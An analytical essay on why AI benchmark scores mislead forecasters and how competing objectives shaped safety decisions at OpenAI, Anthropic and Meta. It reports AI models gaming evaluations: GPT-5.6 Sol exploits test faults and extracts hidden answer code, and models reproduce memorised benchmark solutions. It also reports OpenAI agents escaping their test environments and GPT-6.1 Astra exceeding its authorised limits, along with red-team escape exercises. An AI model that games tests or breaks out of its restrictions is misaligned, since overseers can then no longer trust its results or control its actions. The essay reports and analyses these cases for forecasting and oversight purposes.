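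Longer answers and neater formatting explain only part of the difference. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version only fell to fifth place when the Arena corrected for both. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

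A real model earned the 1417, so the score did show that Meta could build a model that Arena voters liked. But it was little evidence of what people could do with the version of Maverick they downloaded. Whether the score misled a forecaster depends on which of the two they were trying to predict.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million comparisons from the Arena leaderboard, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also sampled the site between January and March 2025 and found 27 unreleased Meta models under test shortly before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 from Google. The Arena published scores only for models that the companies went on to release.

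Testing many versions raises the best score even if all are equally good, because each score includes some luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues, many of whom work for the AI company Cohere, submitted two identical copies of one of its models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 such scores would on average be about two standard errors above the mean. A company could therefore gain about 20 points by testing 27 identical models and publishing the highest score.

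The real effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that they chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive.

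LMArena is right that new votes remove the luck, but real differences between versions remain, and these can be larger. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a bigger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena thinks it is good if its site helps companies find their best model. That is fair if Arena votes are a good guide to general usefulness, but a company that chooses its release by Arena score will tend to choose a model that suits the Arena in particular.

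Developers can also train for the Arena. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions marked by an AI judge. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that an AI judge can't replace human voters, so the figure can't be applied to the Arena. The experiment still shows that a developer can raise one score a lot without improving as much on other tasks.

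### Faulty coding tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and it passes if the new code satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released this version of the benchmark in 2024 after engineers checked the problems. OpenAI no longer reports the score, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

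OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark), such as tests that required a function name that the description never mentioned. A perfect programmer who relied only on the descriptions might therefore score no more than about 84%.

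A model can score higher on a benchmark if it has already seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included a detail that was missing from the problem description but appeared in the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a GPT-5.2 model, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced parts of the problems or their solutions.

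The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A forecaster therefore can't safely interpret a six-point rise as six points of extra skill. This doesn't prove that memory caused the rise, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken.

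A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks. The agents judged only 531 of the benchmark's tasks to be sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 if the engineers' count is right. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept an incomplete fix, but the agents found only about 30 of these. The model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults, such as a misleading description or a test for something that wasn't in the description.

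Lucky guesses or copying could explain some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral judge of them. However, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The faults affect every company's models, so comparisons between companies are somewhat more reliable than the scores. But some models have seen more of the answers than others, partly because their developers filter training data differently.

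### How the system is run

A language model needs other software, often called a harness, to give it a task, store its notes and carry out its actions. The choice of harness can affect a benchmark score as much as the choice of model.

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference is larger than the total score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, which was about 30%.

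The foundation sensibly treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other companies' models, since those models might also do better with software designed for them. But 99.9% is probably the better guide to what OpenAI can do with Astra. Designing good software around a model is also part of a laboratory's capability, and a common harness is meant to exclude most of it.

Scores also depend on how much computation the model may use for each task. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). In another case, a model with about 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models by combining many attempts at each problem.

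Until recently, extra computation seemed to stop helping fairly soon. James Tillman, in an article for the research organisation Forethought, describes an experiment on competition mathematics in which researchers trained two models to reason for up to about 24,000 tokens. The first model kept all its reasoning in context, and its score levelled off at about 30% when it was allowed to reason for longer. The second model's harness deleted all but the latest part of its reasoning at regular intervals, and the model continued from what was left. Its score had reached about 35% and was still rising when the researchers stopped at 128,000 tokens.

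Tillman thinks that leading companies' models began to improve in a similar way around the end of 2025. His evidence is indirect because the companies don't publish how much computation they use per task in training. He also mentions contrary evidence from METR, which found that condensing earlier work did not lengthen the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

If he is right, a failed test shows only that a model couldn't do the task within the evaluator's budget. The company that owns the model may be able to spend a hundred times as much on a problem it cares about. Its best result then depends on how it divides its compute, specifically how many chips it is willing to take away from training and from customers.

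### How an evaluator counts rule-breaking

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tested it on a set of software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

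METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. An increase that large would take about two and a half years at the doubling time of 207 days that Kwa and colleagues measured for earlier models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours is close to Claude Opus 4.6's result and less impressive than Claude Mythos's. If cheating counted as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well ahead of both, so even the companies' ranking depends on the scoring rule.

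Each rule suits a slightly different purpose. An employer who wants working code would count cheating as failure, but that may underestimate the model's skill, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Someone worried about a model escaping its restrictions would be interested in the cheating itself, although a quick exploit in a 20-hour task does not show that the model can do 20 hours of work. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

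METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, partly from other scores that OpenAI had shared and partly from the long-term trend. This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but because METR relied on the trend, a forecaster can't use its judgement as new evidence that the trend has continued.

The amount of cheating also depends on how the developer trained the model. METR adds that the wording of its own instructions probably matters. Two laboratories with equally skilled models could therefore get very different time horizons if one had done more to discourage cheating.

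### How long models stay unpublished

Companies usually have a model for some time before they release it. Outsiders rarely know when a model was ready, so they can only work out the minimum delay from public dates.

- **Claude Mythos Preview.** METR tested an early version of this Anthropic model in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May. The score therefore reached the chart at least 38 days after the test, and possibly as many as 68.
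- **GPT-6 Astra.** Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. OpenAI began offering it to selected customers on 3 September, 27 days later.
- **An unnamed OpenAI model.** OpenAI used it for a claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in September 2026. When the company published 722 more mathematical manuscripts from the model on 6 October, it had still not released it, according to The Next Web.

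Delays of this length matter moderately for forecasts of the best system anywhere. If time horizons double every 207 days, a ten-week delay means the company's internal model has a time horizon about 26% longer than its newest public model's. If they double twice as fast, the difference is about 60%.

A constant delay between internal progress and release shifts the trend line to a later date without changing its slope, so a forecaster who knows the delay can correct for it. Changes in the delay are harder to correct for. If the delay grows from one month to four over a year, the models released that year show only nine months of internal progress, and capability seems to grow a quarter more slowly than it does. A forecaster who sees only the releases could easily conclude that research has slowed.

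Companies can also publish scores for models that nobody outside the company can use. When Meta announced Llama 4, it claimed that the largest version, Behemoth, which was still training, beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks. A company can also delay a release indefinitely, as OpenAI did when it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Benchmarks and military contingencies

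Marshall defined military power relative to a particular opponent in a particular kind of war. A benchmark similarly ties a claim about capability to a stated task. "This model fixes 80% of these software problems with these tools" is a much clearer claim than "this model is more capable".

The main difference between a benchmark and a battle is that an enemy changes its plans in response to an attack, while a mathematics problem stays the same whatever method a model tries. Success on a test also doesn't require a rival to fail, as winning a battle does, so two laboratories can both score 98%. Scores on a single fixed test always put the models in a single order, so they avoid Marshall's puzzle about three countries that each beat one of the others.

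A model's score on Chatbot Arena comes from contests with other models, decided by voters. The Arena's formula assumes that if model A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. That assumption could fail if, say, voters' preferences depend on which two styles of answer they see together. The scores also depend on which models remain available for comparison, and Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had stopped using 205 of the 243 models they studied without announcing it.

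Some uses of AI involve an opponent. A test in which a model breaks into a fixed computer network doesn't show how well it would do against defenders with better software, perhaps including their own AI. Marshall's objection applies almost unchanged here, but it is much weaker for tasks such as proving theorems.

A benchmark whose answers are in the training data can mislead forecasters, much as Russia's undemanding military exercises misled analysts before 2022. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. This question is closer to a contingency than most benchmarks are, because it specifies who is using the model and how much they can spend.

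### What better testing can remove

A forecaster could reasonably reply that better testing solves most of these problems. A combined index does not depend on any one faulty benchmark, secret questions are harder to train on, and independent evaluators can test every model in the same way. The Llama 4 dispute supports this reply, because LMArena exposed the gap between the two versions by testing the public Maverick. Under the policy it published in September 2025, LMArena lists only generally available models. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

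How much an index helps depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose each benchmark's error has the same standard deviation σ, and the errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of ρ. The error in the average of *n* benchmarks then has a standard deviation of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With 41 benchmarks, the number in Epoch AI's index, independent errors would average out to about 0.16σ. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the remaining error is 0.47σ, and even an unlimited number of benchmarks would leave 0.45σ. The 0.2 is illustrative, but some correlation is likely because a developer that trains heavily for exam-style questions will gain on many tests at once.

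Outsiders can't check secret questions for faults, however, as they can with public ones. OpenAI was able to check SWE-bench, and such checks matter because about a third of that benchmark's successor turned out to be faulty. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private evaluators, which hide some or all of their testing process. The questions may not stay secret either, because an evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's own servers.

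Independent testing under uniform conditions makes comparisons fairer but can't correct faults in the benchmark itself. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes testing all models with the same set-up on a benchmark that OpenAI later found to be faulty. A uniform set-up also doesn't show what each laboratory could achieve with its own software and a larger budget.

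Independent evaluators depend on the developer for access, too. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Better testing improves forecasts least for models that a company keeps to itself. If evaluators had regular access to unreleased models, forecasters could measure past release delays and correct for them. They would still have to predict how long the company will hold back its next model, which depends on how its leaders will weigh safety, revenue and competition.

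## How competing objectives shaped decisions at AI companies

A company that delays releasing a model to make it safer gives up revenue. It faces similar trade-offs whenever it assigns chips or staff, because a chip that is serving customers can't also train a new model or run a safety experiment.

At Anthropic, research and sales depend on each other. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's latest quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old. Safety work draws on the same resources. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus describes this work as resource-intensive, with an uncertain return. The company must also pay for about $895 billion in committed purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months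 (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)).

Groups inside a company also have interests of their own. According to *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023), an essay by a former manager, leaders who stop a project have to find other work for its staff, employees who don't know the plan may fear for their jobs and press for a restart, and researchers who disagree can join a rival. The essay relies mostly on personal experience and conversations with people at AI companies, so it is better evidence that these pressures exist than that they strongly influence decisions.

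Commercial and safety aims sometimes coincide. In September 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that people won't use AI agents that disobey them, which gives companies a commercial reason to pay for some safety work.

How companies settle the conflicts that remain could be explained in three ways, which roughly match Allison's three models. A single planner may weigh risk against competition and choose what is best for the company. Staff may be following an established routine. Or groups within the company may bargain, so that the result depends on which group has more influence.

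### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that OpenAI would use 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" for this work over the next four years.

OpenAI promised 20% of only the compute it had secured by July 2023, which was much less than it sounded. If its total compute doubled every year, that amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four. OpenAI didn't specify a schedule either, so it could have kept its promise while giving the team very little until the final year.

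The team lasted ten months, until Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had in July 2023.

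A single planner could have made this promise and then broken it. In 2023 the pledge helped OpenAI attract safety researchers and reassure governments, and the company gave up little until the team asked for the chips. By then OpenAI also needed them for ChatGPT's users and new models. Economists call this time inconsistency, where the best plan to announce today may no longer be the best plan to follow later.

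Bargaining is an equally plausible explanation for the refusals. In November 2023 Sutskever, the team's most senior advocate, voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat and probably much of his influence. If OpenAI was already refusing the team's requests in the summer of 2023, and treated other research teams the same way, a general shortage would explain most of the refusals. Bargaining would be more likely if the refusals began after November while other teams received more. Fortune's account doesn't settle which explanation is right, and OpenAI has not published the team's allocation.

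### OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, and the company stopped parts of its work twice.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning meant for models it planned to deploy | The pause lasted two weeks |
| August | Kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold | The run restarted on 28 August |
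| About 20 September | Paused training of its most capable models, and much of its own use of them | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Reported 28 September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

The August dates come from Axios and from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards,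 but they had not verified the repairs.

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A planner would have had good reasons to do this. Another serious incident could bring lawsuits and stricter regulation, and OpenAI had only just begun selling GPT-6 Astra, so it had fairly little to lose by waiting.

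Competitive pressure on OpenAI to release a new model grew during the autumn. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that by the time GPT-6.2 Astra appeared, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on a combined index. On that index the new model scored 62, ahead of Gemini's 60 but behind Fable's 65. The timing of the release therefore suited OpenAI's competitive interests, though the company may simply have released the model when it was ready.

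Routine could also explain the pauses, since engineers who find a flaw stop the affected work, repair it, test the repair and start again. The two pauses were about equally long, although one came before OpenAI launched its flagship and the other after. If competition had determined their length, they might have differed more. But two pauses are little evidence, and a rational planner would also wait for the repairs.

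The bargaining explanation is hard even to start testing, because no public account identifies who argued for a longer or shorter pause, though security staff and product managers presumably wanted different things. OpenAI's internal records could help. If it wrote down its conditions for restarting before each pause and kept to them, that would support the routine explanation, whereas conditions that changed after product teams complained would support bargaining. It would also help to know how OpenAI used the chips during the pauses. If it used them to serve customers, the pauses cost much less than they appear to have, and even a planner mainly interested in profit might have accepted them easily.

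The two pauses are weak evidence about whether OpenAI could stop for a year, because in both cases staff had a definite list of repairs to finish. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment”* argues that a harder test would be a pause with no end date, during which many researchers may have nothing useful to do.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, explains that Anthropic replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself on. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

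Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is based on expected consequences: if Anthropic stopped alone, it would lose its position and its rivals would build the dangerous systems anyway.

However, Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, so the argument doesn't explain why it made the promise. Time inconsistency could explain this. A promise to stop requires little sacrifice while the dangerous models are years away, and it may attract cautious researchers and encourage other companies to copy it. The promise becomes harder to keep as those models get closer. To check this, we would need Anthropic's internal estimates from 2023 and early 2026 of how likely it was to have to pause.

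If bargaining explains the new policy, investors are the obvious party to consider. Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round on 12 February, twelve days before the policy took effect. Tech Trenches lists these dates but concedes that outsiders can't tell whether one event caused the other. The order of events slightly weakens the simplest explanation, that investors withheld money until Anthropic had dropped its promise, although they could have known that it was going to do so.

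The decision also fits Cyert and March's theory that firms adjust their targets towards what similar firms achieve. Anthropic had already revised the policy several times, and its main competitors had not adopted an equally firm pledge. A forecaster who applied this theory in 2025 might have predicted that the pledge would weaken, but not the month. A forecaster who treated the company as a single planner would probably have predicted the same, so the revision is poor evidence for choosing between the two approaches.

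If Anthropic's rivals accepted a binding rule on pauses, then on Kaplan's reasoning Anthropic should restore its own promise, since it would no longer be acting alone. If some group inside the company had opposed the promise for other reasons, such as the harm to its projects, that group would probably resist restoring it. Anthropic's response would be much better evidence of why it dropped the promise than the events of February are.

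### Anthropic's position on slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. He believed "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety research (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI joined the call, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*.

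Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. In the launch announcement, Anthropic explained that the call to slow down applied only to future models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected companies to be able to train soon. In thezvi's interpretation of the October prospectus, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators unilaterally but made any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.

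One planner could hold all these positions. Suppose five companies contribute equally to a shared risk. A company that slows down alone bears the whole commercial cost and removes at most a fifth of the risk, perhaps less if its customers move to a faster rival. If all five slow down together, each keeps its place in the market and the risk falls much further. So a planner may sincerely want a general slowdown and still refuse to go first. The same planner might also release Opus 5.5 if it thought the model added little to the risk.

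The essay and the prospectus may differ in tone partly because such documents usually serve different purposes. A chief executive can use an essay to persuade people. Lawyers write a prospectus to warn investors about everything that could cost them money, and they avoid promises the company might not keep. Anthropic therefore warned in its prospectus that rivals with fewer safety measures might improve their models faster, as Yeni Şafak reports. A forecaster who treated the two documents as equally direct evidence of Anthropic's plans would ignore who wrote them and why.

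Some people inside Anthropic also wanted more caution. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, warning that companies were racing towards superintelligence, and his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Amodei's essay appeared four days later. It could have been a response to discontented staff, but Amodei could equally have begun it weeks before. Dated drafts would help establish when he started writing.

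The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected that some of the warnings from AI companies were marketing ahead of their share sales. That would be another form of planning for profit. But shares in AI companies fell sharply after the essay, so publishing it was a risky way for a company to promote its upcoming share sale.

Anthropic's position may have changed again when its shares began trading on 19 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduces a statement in which Amodei promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. He attached no condition about competitors. Taken literally, his promise means Anthropic would wait even if its rivals did not, whereas the prospectus implies that it might go ahead.

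Nothing that happened up to November showed which of these two readings is correct. They will imply different decisions if Anthropic concludes that it can train a model that fully automates AI research, can't show that the model would be safe, and sees a rival preparing to train one anyway. Anyone forecasting when such a model will exist has to decide which statement to believe.

### Meta's delay of Muse

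Meta's Muse is an AI agent that carries out tasks in a user's apps and accounts. It runs on Muse Spark, a model that came out separately in April 2026, though reports sometimes describe Muse itself as a model.

Meta could have released a version of its AI agent, Muse, in April, according to Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, but it delayed the launch to improve security (BOL News' *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments*). In August, an agent from Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, became popular. Mark Zuckerberg then told his two senior AI executives, Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman, that Muse was ready despite the risks, according to three people with knowledge of the meeting (The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*). Meta released it on 8 September.

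Meta denies that Zuckerberg acted because of Instinct. In an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*, he later said "I held Muse back for a few months" to make it a better product. But employees were still reporting security problems in the week of the launch, and Clubic's *Meta a-t-elle précipité le lancement de Muse pour devancer un concurrent ?* cites a report of hurried repairs shortly before it.

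The same calculation could explain both the delay and the release. A planner would release Muse once another month of testing was worth less than another month on the market. In April, further testing probably removed serious flaws, and no rival threatened Meta's position. By August, the worst flaws may have been gone, and each extra month risked losing users to Instinct. The gamble seems to have succeeded commercially, since more than 6.6 million people downloaded the app and OpenAI's agent arrived three weeks after Meta's.

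Meta's launch schedule from before August would test this account. If managers had already chosen early September, Instinct probably made little difference, but if they had planned for November, the anonymous sources' version would look much stronger. Shah said that Muse had crossed the minimum safety level for release. The launch could have been the routine end of a testing programme if Meta had fixed that level in April, but not if it lowered the level in August.

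There is little public evidence of bargaining. The sources describe a chief executive giving an order and his subordinates carrying it out. Wang and Friedman had joined Meta in 2025, and some of Zuckerberg's longtime lieutenants doubted that Wang could catch up with rivals, so both men had reason to want a success. They also knew about the safety concerns, but nobody has reported that they opposed the launch or that anyone else tried to stop it.

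### How AI companies differ from military bureaucracies

Marshall's theory relied on old institutions such as the branches of the Soviet armed forces, which had long histories, separate careers for their officers and budget shares that they mostly managed to protect. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic only in 2021, and it had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. If Schlesinger was right that coordination becomes disproportionately harder as an organisation grows, Anthropic's leaders should find it much easier than an army's leaders to impose one policy.

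The companies also change direction faster. At Anthropic, research's share of compute spending rose from about half to two thirds in a year. Zuckerberg restructured Meta's whole AI division in 2025 around what he called "personal superintelligence".

But AI companies have commitments that resemble Marshall's existing programmes. Mint reports that about half of Anthropic's long-term purchases and leases fall due by the end of 2030, and the company must pay for much of the compute even if it doesn't use it. These contracts commit Anthropic to paying for chips but leave it free to decide how to use them. OpenAI could stop training its best models within days, whereas a military that has ordered submarines can't turn them into tanks. Contracts may therefore help a forecaster estimate a company's total compute several years ahead, but they are very little help in predicting how much of it will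 go to training, customers or safety.

AI companies' safety promises have been less durable than their contracts. When a company abandons a safety promise, there is usually no supplier who can sue. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months and Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted 29 months, both well short of the four to five years over which Marshall trusted existing military programmes.

Companies also differ from armies in how quickly competition exposes their mistakes. A peacetime army can keep a bad doctrine for decades because no battle tests it, while an AI company learns within weeks whether customers prefer a rival's model. It is therefore safer to treat a company as a single planner when forecasting decisions that customers notice, such as those about prices, coding ability and release dates. Customers can't see whether a company gave its safety researchers the chips it promised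 them, so the market does little to correct a decision like that.

Competition does not always affect decisions quickly, either. On 30 September 2026, before its share sale, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. That would cover almost two years of payments at the rate committed for the next 12 months. Cyert and March would call some of this money slack, which gives leaders room to pursue aims that investors might not choose, at least for a while.

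### Founder control and the single planner

Anthropic's seven founders hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and four of them can decide an ordinary question. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the company's seven directors, but thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Anthropic has argued that concentrating control in fewer hands will reduce the risks from AI, according to Daily Sabah. At Meta, one founder, Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each.

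A planner model may suit companies where one person or a small group can overrule everyone else, because internal bargaining should matter less there. The Muse launch fits this view, as does Krasner's argument that a president who cares enough about a decision can impose it.

However, the single-planner assumption requires a consistent goal as well as a single decision-maker. Founder control doesn't guarantee one, even if every founder is perfectly rational. Suppose Anthropic's founders had to vote on who should get a batch of new chips, and their preferences were as follows:

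- Three founders prefer research to customers, and customers to safety work.
- Two prefer customers to safety work, and safety work to research.
- Two prefer safety work to research, and research to customers.

Suppose a company's seven founders vote on their priorities two at a time. They prefer research to serving customers by five votes to two, and serving customers to safety work by five to two, but they prefer safety work to research by four to three. The group has no consistent ranking, so the result depends on the order in which it votes. There is no evidence that Anthropic's founders disagree in this way, and people who left OpenAI to start a company together may agree on most things. But a forecaster who treats them as one planner is assuming that they agree.

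Founders may also care about things other than profit. Each Anthropic founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the shares they held at listing and still have a say in the controlling vote, so a founder could help run the company with little of their original financial stake. This may be useful if it lets founders put safety first, but it makes their decisions harder to infer from the company's financial interests.

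People with formal control of a company may also lack the power to make their decisions stick. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Shares with extra votes would protect Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders from a board or outside investors, but wouldn't stop their most valuable researchers from leaving, so a forecaster may still need to know what those researchers want.

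Zuckerberg and Amodei have also made very different choices. In a post of 15 September 2026, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), Zuckerberg said Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its compute to serving people. He contrasted this with racing towards AI that improves itself, which thezvi considers Anthropic's core business plan. Meta has 3.5 billion users and makes most of its money from advertising, which explains part of the difference and could be included in a planner model. It would be harder to deduce from either company's accounts how dangerous its leader believes self-improving AI to be, or how much profit he would give up to avoid it.

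Founder control therefore makes an organisation simpler to describe, but it can make a forecast depend heavily on a few individuals. These people are easier to study than Soviet officials were, because they publish essays, give interviews and leave a record of earlier decisions. But their public statements, like Soviet military journals, are an uncertain guide, and a few past decisions can't reliably show how someone will act when the stakes are far higher.

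The dependence also becomes a bigger problem the further ahead a forecast looks. A forecaster looking one year ahead can reasonably assume that Zuckerberg will still run Meta and that Anthropic's founders will still control their company. Over ten years, some of them will probably leave. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, once enough of Anthropic's founders have left, their special voting power ends and the Long-Term Benefit Trust gains control. The people who will then elect the Trust's directors may not have joined the Trust yet.

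## Whether differences between organisations cancel out in industry-wide trends

A forecaster who only wants to know when some company will develop a given capability may not need to know who will run Anthropic in ten years. If Anthropic slows down, OpenAI or Google may develop it instead. The industry's past trend also already includes the effects of the usual bad planning, internal argument and delay at AI companies. As long as these companies don't become much better or worse organised than they were, the forecaster can leave them out of the model.

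The strongest case for counting is that differences between companies cancel out across the industry. This can be true even if a company's decisions can determine whether it succeeds or fails. It requires only that companies' decisions differ enough to offset one another, and that the mix of good and bad decisions stays about the same.

### How regular the trends have been

Epoch AI drew a straight line through the 13 models that set a record on its capabilities index between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year, and every model is within about 2.2 points of it, which is less than two months of progress.

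The line has also passed a small test on a score that was not used to fit it. Epoch AI downloaded its data on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The line predicted a record of 165.3 for 3 September. Astra scored 166, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Other estimates of the current rate are close to this one. Epoch AI earlier found about 15 points a year since April 2024, and its *Machine Learning Trends* gave 15.5 in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. The estimates differ on when the fast period began, with start dates ranging from January to September 2024. The scores also change slightly as new results come in. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 points in Lee's comparison but 166 by late October, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*.

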